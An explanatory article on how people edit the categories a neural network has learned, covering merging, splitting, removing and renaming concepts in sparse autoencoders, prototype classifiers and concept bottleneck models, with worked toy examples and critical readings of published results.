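# How people can merge, split, remove and rename the concepts a neural network has learned

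## What it means to edit a category that a network has learned

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting internal settings, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. During training, the network learns to treat some inputs alike and others differently, and these groupings are its learned categories. In concept editing, a person merges two categories, splits one, switches one off or gives one a better name. People do this mostly to stop a model from relying on an irrelevant cue, and sometimes only to make its explanations easier to follow.

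### Activations and the groups they form

A layer consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and, usually after one more simple step, outputs a single number, its activation. A higher activation means a stronger response to the input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, and inputs that produce similar lists get similar treatment in every later layer. An input belongs to a category to the extent that it produces the activations that represent the category, and the network stores no separate list of members.

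In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) looked for such groupings in an image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The training labels named scenes ("airfield", "hangar", "runway") but never objects. For each unit, the researchers marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1%, and compared those regions with the outlines that a separate vision model drew for 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours. Unit 150 responded to airplanes. Its regions matched the airplane outlines only loosely, with an overlap of 9.0% of the area that either covered. The unit did much better as a detector. On a different collection of photographs, a single cut-off on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Presumably training produced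 this category because detecting airplanes helps the network tell a runway from a road.

The same layer had several units for "airplane" and several for "head", so the network's categories did not correspond one to one with the words people use. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) questions whether such evidence shows that networks store human concepts in single units at all. Most editing methods avoid this dispute by changing the network, or attaching something to it, so that a person can inspect its categories one at a time.

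### Four forms in which people see learned categories

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) works with PIP-Net, an image classifier that assigns each small patch of a photograph to one of its prototypes, which are learned visual parts. The classifier finds the strongest match for each prototype anywhere in the image, then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those matches. A person sees a prototype as a row of the ten training patches that activate it most. The row might show ten wings, or it might show a mix of wings and heads that the network has grouped under one prototype.

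A learned category can also be a cluster of encodings. An encoding is the list of numbers that a network produces for one object, or for one aspect of it such as colour. A clustering algorithm groups encodings that are close together and gives each cluster an arbitrary symbol. A new object takes the symbol of the nearest stored example. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), which learns from unlabelled pictures of simple shapes, divided purple objects between two symbols.

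In a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts before training starts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to predict ten clinical concepts from a knee x-ray, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then to grade the arthritis from those ten values alone. The names come from radiologists, but training still determines which image features activate each concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that people can also add a bottleneck to a trained network, using 50 pairs of example images per concept.

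Language models mostly call for the fourth form, the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few units out of a large dictionary:

â(x) = b + h₁(x)d₁ + h₂(x)d₂ + … + hₘ(x)dₘ

Here â(x) is the rebuilt list of activations for input x, and b is a constant. Each hⱼ(x) is the activation of unit j, which is zero for most units on any given input, and dⱼ is a direction, the fixed pattern of numbers that the unit adds whenever it is active. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) call the pair (hⱼ, dⱼ) a latent and keep the word "feature" for the property that one or more latents may capture. The best-known example is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude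 3 Sonnet. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic, which made the model, reports that it does so for English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek text and for pictures.

### Label, membership and use

An edit can change a learned category's label, membership or use. The label is the words attached to the category, and the membership is the set of inputs that activate it. The use is what the rest of the network does with the activation. In a classifier, this is the weight the category carries towards each class. In a sparse autoencoder, it is the direction the latent adds and what later layers compute from it.

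A concept's name can easily fail to match the inputs that activate it. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* that a concept named "has stripes" may respond to a background texture that tends to accompany stripes, and an ordinary bottleneck gives its user no way to check. Similarly, people name latents after the inputs that activate them most strongly, but a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that most of the inputs that activate the bridge latent have nothing to do with the bridge, so the name describes only the strongest activations.

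The gap between membership and use is harder to see, because nothing in a row of example patches reveals it. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, build their account of debugging on this gap. They consider models that score a class y as a weighted sum of concept activations,

score(y) = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₖcₖ(x),

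and they distinguish faults in how the model defines the concepts c from faults in how it weighs them with w. The two need different repairs, and a perfectly sensible concept can carry an absurd weight. For sparse autoencoders there is even a proof that the two vary independently. Suvorikova and colleagues construct latents that are active on exactly the same inputs and add unrelated directions, and others that add the same direction and are never active together.

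### Merge, split, remove and rename

Researchers have not settled on terms for these operations. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) observe that existing methods mostly support one kind of intervention each and share no representation that a person could edit. This section therefore defines each operation by what it changes.

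**Renaming** a category changes only its label. The network computes exactly what it did before, though the new label may describe the category better or worse than the old one. Some operations with similar names do more. Colamonaco and colleagues, for example, let a person "relabel" a prototype by changing an entry in the table that links prototypes to concepts. If a patch that used to count as red no longer does, the concept "red" has lost members, and predictions can change.

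**Removing** a category means stopping the network from using it. Inputs may still activate the category, but the activation no longer reaches the output. Bau and colleagues did this by forcing a unit's output to zero, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set a concept's weight to zero for one class, so that "dog" no longer counted towards "table" but could still count towards other classes. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which removal means estimating the model that training would have produced if the concept had never been in the data. In a system of clusters, deleting one cluster enlarges its neighbours, because each of its objects moves to the nearest remaining cluster.

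**Splitting** a category divides its members into separate groups, so that heads and wings, for example, activate different units. Each group needs its own label and weight. The obvious start is to copy the old weight to both, but this doesn't determine what the weights should be later.

**Merging** two categories means pooling their members under one unit. If the network used the two categories differently, the merge must change how it uses at least one of them.

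Two other interventions resemble these but leave every category unchanged. The first is value correction, in which a person overrides a concept's value on a single input. In Koh and colleagues' example, a radiologist sees that what the model took for a bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray, resets that value, and gets a new grade for that patient. The model will treat the next x-ray as before. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such a correction local and a change to the weights global.

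The other is steering, which means turning a category up or down while the network produces an output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does this by clamping, or holding a latent's activation at a chosen value whatever the input. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) adds the latent's direction to the model's activations. According to the forum post *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, when the bridge latent was turned up far enough, Claude presented itself as the physical bridge and brought it up in answer to almost every query. When the clamping stops, the latent has the same membership and direction as before. Holding a latent at zero permanently, however, is removal.

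### A toy model

Suppose a classifier scores photographs for "waterbird" with three learned categories, each of which is 1 when active and 0 otherwise:

score = 1.5 × water-A + 0.5 × water-B + 1.0 × beak-or-wing

On a photograph where water-A and beak-or-wing are active, the score is 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5.

Renaming water-A to "open water" leaves the score on this photograph at 2.5 and doesn't change the score on any other photograph. Removing water-A lowers the score to 1.0. A value correction that sets water-A to 0 on this photograph also gives 1.0, so you can't tell the two apart from this score alone. They differ on the next photograph with water in it, where water-A still adds 1.5 after the correction but adds nothing after the removal. Clamping water-A at 3 would raise the score to 5.5.

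Now split beak-or-wing into "beak" and "wing", each with a copied weight of 1.0. If the photograph shows only a beak, the score stays at 2.5. If it shows both, two units are active where there was one, and the score rises to 3.5. So even the most cautious split, with copied weights and perfectly sorted members, changes some outputs. (Real methods depart from this simple scheme; Michalski and colleagues copy the weights at first, then reset and retrain them.)

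Merging the two water categories is more awkward. A person who looks at the example patches sees water in both and reasonably concludes that they show the same thing. But the merged category can have only one weight, and using the mean of 1.5 and 0.5, which is 1.0, lowers the photograph's score from 2.5 to 2.0. The table gives the scores for three kinds of photograph, all with beak-or-wing active, assuming the merged category is 1 whenever either old category would have been.

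| Water categories active before the merge | Score before | Merged weight 1.0 | Merged weight 1.5 | Merged weight 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water-A only | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| water-B only | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| both | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

No single weight preserves all three rows. Each weight above 1.0 preserves one row and disturbs the others, and the mean preserves none. The network gave water-A three times the weight of water-B. This may reflect a real difference, such as that between open sea and garden ponds, or an accident of training, and the patches alone are not enough to determine which.

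### Four premises

The case for letting people edit learned categories depends on four premises. If all four hold, a person who edits a network gets the behaviour they wanted.

1. People can read the categories.
2. Their judgement of the categories is right.
3. The edit changes the computation as intended.
4. What lies outside the edit does not undo it.

A person can read a category without having a word for it, as long as they can tell from some examples which new inputs belong. They may be unable to do this even when the examples are clear pictures. Bontempelli and colleagues describe a prototype that activates on a yellow square. The cause may be the colour, the shape or both, and someone who sees only yellow squares cannot tell which.

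Judging whether an edit is right depends more on knowledge of the subject than of machine learning, so a birdwatcher or a radiologist might make a good editor. But an edit can be judged by more than one standard. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling, where swelling accompanies the disease but doesn't cause it. A doctor who removes the concept because it is not a cause is correct about the medicine, but the model's grades will probably get worse. Whether the edit is good depends on whether the doctor wants the model to reason acceptably or to score well on similar patients.

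An edit can still go wrong in the computation after a sound reading and a defensible judgement. In the toy model, if the classifier outputs "waterbird" at any score above 2.2, merging the two kinds of water by the mean turns a correct answer into a miss. There is also evidence that an edit can affect mainly the category it is meant to change. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that mattered most for "ski resort", accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. But the researchers picked those units by measuring their effect on accuracy, and a person who picks categories by eye doesn't have that measurement.

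The last premise concerns what the editor does not see. Many models have a route from input to output that bypasses the listed categories. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add one on purpose, a second predictor that takes all of the network's activations and learns to correct errors in the prediction from named concepts. It recovers most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, but it also weakened their edits in a controlled test, which they attribute to traces of the unwanted concept surviving in this second route. Further training can also bring back a removed concept. Bontempelli and colleagues describe a classifier with two prototypes per class, whose positive training images all show a yellow square along with either a green circle or a pink triangle. If the model is penalised for using the square as prototype 1, it can learn the square again as prototype 2.

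## Merging categories

In the toy model, merging two categories that both seemed to represent water changed the scores, because the network used them differently. So before merging two categories, it helps to check both whether they have the same members and whether the network uses them in the same way. The measures researchers use to find duplicates often give different results.

### Three measures of sameness

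Suvorikova and colleagues define three measures for the latents of sparse autoencoders and use them to compare one autoencoder with another. They don't merge anything, but the formulas also apply to two latents that a person is considering merging. As before, latent j has an activation hⱼ(x) on input x and adds a direction dⱼ, here scaled to length 1.

The simplest measure compares the directions:

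direction(j, k) = dⱼ · dₖ

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Co-activation compares the inputs on which the latents are active. With E for the average over inputs,

co-activation(j, k) = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²])

This is 0 if the latents are never active on the same input and 1 if they are always active together in the same proportion.

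The remaining measure compares what the latents do to the model's output. Write a(x) for the activations that the autoencoder reads, and F for everything the later layers compute from them. Taking latent j away changes the output by

eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(a(x)),

and the measure asks whether the changes for two latents point the same way:

effect(j, k) = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² · E‖eₖ‖²)

where ‖e‖ is the length of e.

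Two small examples prove that direction and co-activation can disagree completely. First, suppose the activations always point the same way and vary only in strength. One latent is active for strengths up to 2, and another for strengths above 2. Their direction score is 1 and their co-activation is 0. Now suppose the activations always contain two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, with one latent for each. The direction score is 0 and the co-activation is 1. The autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly in both examples, so poor training does not explain the disagreement.

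Effect also cannot determine whether two latents should be merged, because it depends on their co-activation. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the later layers respond to changes in the same linear way on every input, effect equals co-activation times the similarity of the two latents' directions after the later layers have transformed them. Low co-activation therefore produces a low effect score. Two latents that are never active together score 0 on effect even without the linear assumption, because at least one of the two changes is zero on every input.

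### Parts, wholes and siblings

Merging matters most when an autoencoder has divided one category among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Suvorikova and colleagues model the simplest case, in which one autoencoder has a single latent for a whole category, such as text about coffee, and another has several latents with the same direction. Each of these has the same activation as the single latent on its own share of the inputs and is zero on the rest.

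Let a latent's energy be its average squared activation, m for the whole and mᵢ for part i. The product of the two activations equals the part's squared activation on the part's inputs and zero everywhere else, so its average is mᵢ. The co-activation of part and whole is then

mᵢ / √(m · mᵢ) = √(mᵢ/m).

A part with half of the whole's energy has a co-activation of 0.71 with the whole, and a part with a tenth of the energy has 0.32. Two sibling parts have a co-activation of 0, although their directions are identical.

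Yet siblings are ideal candidates for a merge. A merged latent with activation h₁ + h₂ adds (h₁ + h₂)d, the same as the two latents added before, so nothing changes in the later layers. A search that proposed every pair with a co-activation above 0.5 would match the half to its whole but miss the tenth and the siblings. The table lists this case with others in which a measure is misleading, assuming the later layers are linear.

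| Pair of latents | Direction | Co-activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two siblings from a split | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A whole and a part with a tenth of its energy | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Always active together, perpendicular directions | 0 | 1 | anywhere from −1 to 1 |
| Sometimes active together, nearly parallel directions, opposite effects | 0.98 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Choosing which latents to merge by their co-activation wrongly selects pairs that merely occur together. If nearly every waterbird in a set of photographs sits on water, the latents for water and for the bird will have a high co-activation. Merging them may barely change the output on those photographs, but afterwards nobody can remove the water without also removing the bird. People often edit a network to separate an irrelevant cue from the real one, and this merge prevents that.

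Choosing latents to merge by how similar their directions are would wrongly select the pair in the last row. Suvorikova and colleagues construct this pair from two directions that share a large component that the later layers ignore, and differ in a small component that those layers use. A merged latent pointing midway between the two would have no effect on the output, so the model would lose whatever each latent did when it was active alone.

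Real latents can be harder to classify. In TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, the researchers found two latents from separately trained autoencoders that both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". They then allocated the energy of one autoencoder's latents to the other's in the way that minimized the overall mismatch in co-activation, with a small penalty to spread the allocation out. On stories about family, 98.75% of one latent's energy went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of what the other received. Almost half of the broader latent's energy therefore came from other latents, although the top words alone would suggest that the two were duplicates. The researchers add that even a high fraction does not establish that two latents mean the same thing or affect the output in the same way.

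### Automatic merging and its limits

Other methods compare in more detail what activates the latents. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each latent as a distribution over all the hidden states that express it, weighted by activation, instead of as one direction. It uses the distances between these distributions to match latents across layers and to group many of them into a few units.

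*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) groups latents by the words associated with them. For each latent, the method takes the most probable words, up to 90% of the total probability, and averages their embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings). It then clusters latents with similar averages. This could merge a latent for "espresso" with one for "latte" even if the two are never active together. But the clustering doesn't depend on what the model does with either latent, so it could also merge two latents with opposite effects.

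For image classifiers, there is direct evidence of what merging does to accuracy. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, started from networks in which each of 200 bird species had ten prototypes of its own. Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, for instance, each had a separate prototype for the eye. Training pushes the prototypes of different species apart, so two that show the same thing can lie far from each other in the network's encoding. The researchers therefore measured similarity by how the prototypes respond to the training images:

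similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

Here g(x, p) is the strength of the best match for prototype p anywhere in image x. To merge two prototypes, the method deletes one, has its species use the other instead, and adds the deleted prototype's weights to those of the one it kept. It then briefly retrains the final weights before the next round of merges. One merged prototype, which represents a belly brighter than the wings, replaced eighteen prototypes from seventeen species.

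In one of the networks, merging reduced 2,000 prototypes to 400 and left an accuracy of 74.7%. A network that shared 400 prototypes among the species from the start of training reached 68.3%. Merging prototypes by plain distance, instead of by their responses to images, worked about as well in the early rounds but then lost accuracy faster. Comparing responses to images therefore identified duplicates that could not be identified by distance. In the split model, by contrast, duplicates can be identified by direction but not by co-activation.

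Every network also had a critical step after which accuracy fell sharply. This is over-merging, which means merging categories that the network still has to tell apart for its task. Rymarczyk and colleagues advise watching the accuracy on held-out images, which is sensible, but accuracy may drop only after distinct categories have been merged. In their comparison, merging prototypes at random worked surprisingly well even when it removed half of them, presumably because the remaining prototypes and the retrained weights compensated. Steady accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the merged categories were the same.

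They also prove that merging cannot change an image's predicted class if that class leads by more than the sum of the score shifts that could count against it. Under their assumptions, each merged prototype shifts its class's score by at most log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where δ is between 0 and 1 and limits how far apart the merged prototypes may lie. With natural logarithms, this never exceeds 0.82, so a lead of 8.2 is enough after five merges in the leading class and five in a rival. Each further merge raises the required lead, so the guarantee covers fewer images.

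### Merging by replacing a symbol

In *Neural Concept Binder*, a person can merge categories without retraining the network that formed them. The system builds its clusters of encodings in stages.

1. An encoder learns from unlabelled pictures by compressing and redrawing them. It produces a separate list of numbers for each object and divides that list into blocks, which tend to specialise in one property, such as shape or colour.
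2. The clustering algorithm works on each block separately and decides for itself how many clusters to form.
3. The system saves the clusters in a retrieval corpus, a list of pairs. Each pair holds an encoding, either a cluster's average or one of its typical members, and the symbol of that cluster. The system looks up new objects in this list, one block at a time.

The pictures came from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes whose objects have one of three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. On these scenes, most blocks had at most 50 clusters, which leaves ample room for duplicates because there are only eight colours. The two purple clusters, numbers 9 and 10 of one block, come from a simpler version of CLEVR in which size and material are fixed.

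To merge symbols 9 and 10, a person replaces every 10 in that block's list with a 9. The stored encodings don't change, so every object that would have received symbol 10 now receives 9, and all other objects keep their symbols. The person can undo the merge if they kept a copy of the old symbols.

This seems to avoid the problem in the toy model, where no single weight suited both kinds of water, but only because a new classifier learned from the symbols after the revision in the main experiments. A classifier that had already learned different weights for clusters 9 and 10 would have the same problem, since purple objects from cluster 10 would now count as members of cluster 9.

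### What revision did to the puzzles

The main test used Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. Every 4, for example, might be replaced by a picture of yellow spheres. In the standard version, 51 of the 81 cells contain a picture, and the puzzle comes with one to ten example pictures per digit. A decision tree, a classifier based on a series of yes-or-no questions, learns from the examples which symbols go with which digit. It then translates the grid into digits for an ordinary Sudoku solver. A single misread cell can make the puzzle unsolvable.

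The researchers revised the clusters in two ways. In one, GPT-4 looked at example objects from each cluster and proposed clusters to delete or merge. In the other, a program produced the feedback, although the researchers labelled it "human". The table gives the average percentage of puzzles solved over three training runs, with the standard deviation. Shape and colour identify the digits in the simple puzzles, and size and material also matter in the harder ones.

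| Puzzles and revision | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, none | 6.1 ± 4.4 | 47.3 ± 33.1 | 55.0 ± 31.9 | 63.2 ± 27.5 |
| Simple, GPT-4 | 34.6 ± 43.5 | 48.3 ± 34.8 | 54.3 ± 30.9 | 61.8 ± 26.1 |
| Simple, simulated human | 54.4 ± 37.4 | 64.0 ± 28.5 | 67.1 ± 24.8 | 70.1 ± 21.5 |
| Harder, none | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 12.4 ± 8.5 | 26.6 ± 18.5 | 38.2 ± 27.0 |
| Harder, GPT-4 | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 16.2 ± 11.9 | 21.8 ± 15.8 | 27.8 ± 20.1 |
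| Harder, simulated human | 3.2 ± 4.6 | 36.2 ± 32.6 | 44.8 ± 35.6 | 49.0 ± 37.1 |

GPT-4's revisions helped with one or three examples per digit and hurt with five or ten, probably because duplicate symbols do the most harm when examples are scarce. If two symbols stand for purple, a single purple example gives the decision tree only one of them, and merging them fixes this. Ten examples probably include both symbols, so merging them helps little, but any useful distinction the revision removed is still lost. In the harder puzzles, GPT-4's revisions also reduced the share of misread digits from 48.5% to 34.1% with one example per digit, but raised it from 4.5% to 7.2% with ten.

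*Neural Concept Binder* attributes the harm to inconsistent descriptions, which led GPT-4 to remove or merge too much. The merging rule may also have contributed, because it merged two clusters whenever GPT-4's descriptions gave all their example objects a common property. It would merge a cluster of red cubes with a cluster of red spheres because both are red, even in a block meant to distinguish shapes. A newer model than GPT-4 might also describe the objects more reliably.

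The differences are uncertain because there were only three runs and most of the standard deviations are larger than the effects. In the simple puzzles, GPT-4's revisions lowered performance by less than two percentage points, so the evidence for over-merging comes mainly from the harder puzzles.

The rows for the simulated human show much better results, but these are no evidence about real users, because the program had the objects' correct properties to work from. A person would have to recognise those properties in pictures. The program trained a decision tree to predict the properties from the clusters, then deleted the clusters that contributed little to its predictions. The main text describes both kinds of reviser as choosing what to remove or merge, but according to the supplement, the simulation did not include merging.

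Even so, some of its deletions may have worked as merges. If a reviser rejects every cluster in a block, the system gives them all the same symbol, so the block no longer distinguishes anything. If the reviser rejects all but one, the rejected clusters share a symbol. The system removes the rejected encodings from the list only when at least two clusters survive. The gains may therefore come from discarding uninformative distinctions, and the table does not show how much comes from deleting and how much from merging.

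(A further set of results for the simulated human, with 72.7% of the harder puzzles solved from ten examples, leaves out networks whose encodings were poor to begin with. That improvement comes from choosing better networks.)

One small experiment tested merging on its own. The researchers took a block that recorded where objects stood and simulated a user who merged its many clusters into "left" and "right". A classifier could then easily read off which side an object was on. This shows that merging works when someone knows which distinction to keep, but the experiment used a single training run, and position has an obvious dividing line.

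### Switching off grey

*Neural Concept Binder* also includes a test of editing a category that was a misleading cue. In a version of the CLEVR-Hans dataset, the large cubes that defined one class were always grey in the training pictures but could have any colour in the test pictures. A classifier trained on the system's symbols was right on 99.22% of validation pictures, where the cubes were still grey, but on 79.29% of test pictures.

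The researchers tested two remedies on one model, using simulated feedback about which categories were irrelevant. First, they retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on grey, which reduced the problem considerably. Second, they set the activations for grey to zero and retrained the classifier on the remaining activations, which worked better still.

In a classifier that the researchers inspected, the explanation for "large, grey cube" included grey clusters from four different blocks, and one of those clusters also contained red objects. Replacing symbols merges clusters only within a block, so it could not have merged these four. To set grey to zero, a person would have to find each of them, and switching off the mixed cluster would also remove some information about red.

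### Dragging points together

Some systems let people rearrange the encodings themselves. Wei, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *SpaceEditing*, show a classifier's images as points on a flat map, and users drag points to where they think they belong. Retraining then pulls the encoding m of each moved image towards P, a weighted combination of nearby images around its new position, and away from N, a similar combination around its old one. The penalty for each moved image is

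max(‖m − P‖² − ‖m − N‖² + δ, 0),

where δ sets a margin.

Moving an image this way cannot merge two classes. The images in P all have the same label as the moved image, and those in N have other labels, so retraining tightens each class and keeps the classes apart. In *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (2025), a study of a similar system, some participants tried to move related classes closer together, while others pushed whole clusters further apart.

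Wei and colleagues tested their system with an archaeologist dating bronzes, a deep-learning researcher sorting pictures of rubbish, and six graduate students, new to deep learning, sorting pictures of heads by the direction they faced. In all three cases, classification was better than after retraining without edits. But the interface marked wrong predictions and pointed towards the correct class, so a user could have improved the bronze-dating network without using any knowledge of bronzes. The archaeologist found the system hard to start using, despite knowing the subject best.

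### Two greys

Suppose that a colour block has one cluster for grey metal objects and another for grey rubber ones. *Neural Concept Binder* mentions that the system may spread grey over several clusters. Most people would call both clusters grey, so they look like duplicates, and GPT-4's rule would merge them.

Whether this merge is a mistake depends on the task and on the other blocks. In one of the harder puzzles, for example, a 4 might be a grey metal cube and a 7 a grey rubber cube of the same size. If another block records the material, the merge loses nothing and makes the colour easier to learn from few examples. Otherwise, the 4 and the 7 have identical symbols, so the decision tree has to read them as the same digit and the puzzle can't be solved, however many examples there are.

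Co-activation cannot be used to detect this problem. An object receives only one symbol per block, so any two clusters in the same block have a co-activation of 0, whether they are duplicates or opposites. The distance between the encodings, the nearest equivalent of direction, may be small in both versions of the puzzle. A more useful test is to give some grey metal objects the symbol for grey rubber and check whether the classifier's answers change. This resembles the effect measure, but it compares the two categories on the same objects, which avoids the automatic zero. It requires a trained classifier and examples of both materials.

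*Neural Concept Binder* also lets a user check visually whether two clusters represent the same concept. The user replaces an object's encoding in one block with an encoding from another cluster, and the system redraws the object. If swapping between two grey clusters makes a dull cube shiny, the clusters differ in shininess even though both are grey.

Whether to merge can also depend on the task. The Sudoku player who needs the material must keep the two greys separate, but someone who wants to stop a classifier from relying on grey would benefit from merging them under one symbol and switching them off together. If the aim is only to make the explanations easier to read, naming both clusters "grey" is enough and doesn't change the computation.

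## Splitting a category

The two purple clusters divided one colour between two categories, but networks also put several things into one category. Training rewards correct outputs, and a mixed category may produce them about as well as two clean ones would. For example, if a brown head and a striped wing both indicate the same few species, PIP-Net loses little accuracy by treating them as one prototype with one set of weights. Language models also have too few neurons to give each concept its own. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly, which makes single neurons hard to interpret.

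As with a merged latent for water and waterbird, people cannot switch off one part of a mixed category without switching off the rest. A mixed category is also hard to name both briefly and accurately.

### Splitting a prototype by sorting its patches

Michalski and colleagues developed YoursProtoP, a method in which a person splits a PIP-Net prototype by sorting its example patches into two groups. The method uses the way PIP-Net computes activations. Each prototype has a kernel, a set of weights used to compute how well each location in the image matches the prototype. The softmax function then rescales the results at each location so that they add up to 1 across all prototypes. When one prototype's activation rises at a location, others must therefore fall.

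The split has three steps.

1. The method copies the prototype's kernel, along with its weights towards each class.
2. The user labels some of the example patches as concept A and others as concept B. The method adds a reference set of patches on which other prototypes are highly active.
3. The method trains the original kernel to respond to A and the copy to respond to B. It freezes the rest of the network.

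Write p₁ for the activation of the original prototype and p₂ for that of the copy. The training minimises the average of these penalties:

patch in A: −log p₁

patch in B: −log p₂

reference patch: 2 × (d(p₁) + d(p₂)), where d(p) = max(0, −log(1 − p) − 0.1)

Suppose both prototypes start with an activation of 0.45 on a patch in A. The penalty is 0.80, and it falls to 0.11 when p₁ reaches 0.9. At that point p₂ can be at most 0.1, so the formula needs no separate term to stop the copy from responding to A. The reference patches keep the two prototypes from taking over patches that belong to other prototypes. On those patches, an activation below about 0.095 incurs no penalty.

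After this training, the method discards the copied class weights, draws random new ones with the same average and spread as the other weights in that layer, and trains them for one pass through the data. The user therefore chooses what belongs in each new category but not how the network uses it to predict classes. Retraining can correct shifts like the one in the toy model, where a photograph with both a beak and a wing scored too high after the split, but it can also give "head" a weight the user would find absurd.

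Freezing the earlier layers limits which splits are possible. The two kernels can separate heads from wings only if those layers already encode them differently.

PIP-Net has hundreds of prototypes, so Michalski and colleagues also provide an automatic search for those that need splitting. For each prototype, the search compares the network's encodings of the patches that activate it strongly, and links any two whose similarity exceeds a threshold. It then looks for cliques, groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype becomes a candidate if its two largest separate cliques have at least two patches each. The search ranks candidates by the distance between these two cliques, measured between their most similar pair of patches, with the largest distance first. It chooses the threshold that maximizes the sum of these distances over all prototypes. The cliques can also replace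 the user's labels, which makes the whole split automatic.

### What 54 people thought of their splits

Michalski and colleagues tested the method on 54 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for online studies. One group of eighteen worked on photographs of birds, another on cars and a third on cats and dogs. Each group saw the ten prototypes that the clique search ranked highest for its photographs.

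Participants first decided whether each prototype was consistent. If they said no, they came up with two concepts, A and B, and labelled the prototype's patches as A, B or "something else". The system carried out the split during the study. At the end, participants compared the patches of each new prototype with those of the original and chose the more consistent set.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
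| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Judged more consistent after the split | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement on labels between users | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement on labels with the clique search | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| Average time (minutes:seconds) | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |
| Average number of decisions | 120.4 | 113.2 | 95.2 |

Splitting a prototype took ten labels and two comparisons after the initial judgement, and participants spent about three to five seconds on each decision. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all prototypes shown that participants both split and considered improved, which is about 81% for birds, 72% for cars and 57% for pets.

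These figures cover only the ten worst prototypes in each network, which the search had selected, and not ordinary ones. The selected prototypes were probably also the easiest to split, because the search looks for patches that are far apart in the network's encoding, and those are the patches that two kernels can separate while the earlier layers stay frozen. If the network encodes heads and wings almost identically, the search will miss a prototype that mixes them, and a user who finds it by eye may be unable to split it.

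The wording of the questions may have raised the figures too. On the first screen, participants had to say whether they could divide the images into at least two distinct groups, and read that the prototype was inconsistent if they could. Most sets of ten photographs can be divided somehow. On the final screen, participants could see which set of patches came from their own labels, and they may have favoured it for that reason. Someone choosing at random would have picked the new set half the time, so the baseline for the 80% to 88% in the second row is 50%.

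Michalski and colleagues describe no control condition. They could have trained some splits on random labels or another participant's labels, and hidden the origin of each set of patches. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the preference for the new prototypes is due to the labels.

The results for pets are the hardest to interpret. Users agreed on only half of the labels, and the researchers suggest this may be because these prototypes mixed more than two concepts. Yet users considered 80.4% of the results more consistent. Users may have wanted different divisions and each got their own, which is the purpose of a personalised method, or they may have approved of whatever they had made. Both explanations fit the figures, but asking participants to rate one another's splits would help to distinguish them.

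### Purity and accuracy

A prototype's purity, the share of its patches that show its most frequent body part, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers could compute it because the bird photographs are marked with the position of each body part. Splitting the ten selected prototypes raised their average purity from 0.84 to 0.90. The labels for these splits came from the clique search, so the gain shows that the training step works when the groups are well separated. Users' labels for birds agreed with the cliques 92% of the time, so their splits would probably have a similar effect, but the researchers don't report the purity of those splits.

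Accuracy on the bird photographs was 84.3% both before and after the ten splits. This is not surprising, since the method changed only ten prototypes out of hundreds and then retrained their weights. The researchers made more splits on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds assembled from 26 parts. Accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, and most of the gain in purity came from the early splits, so further splitting becomes less worthwhile.

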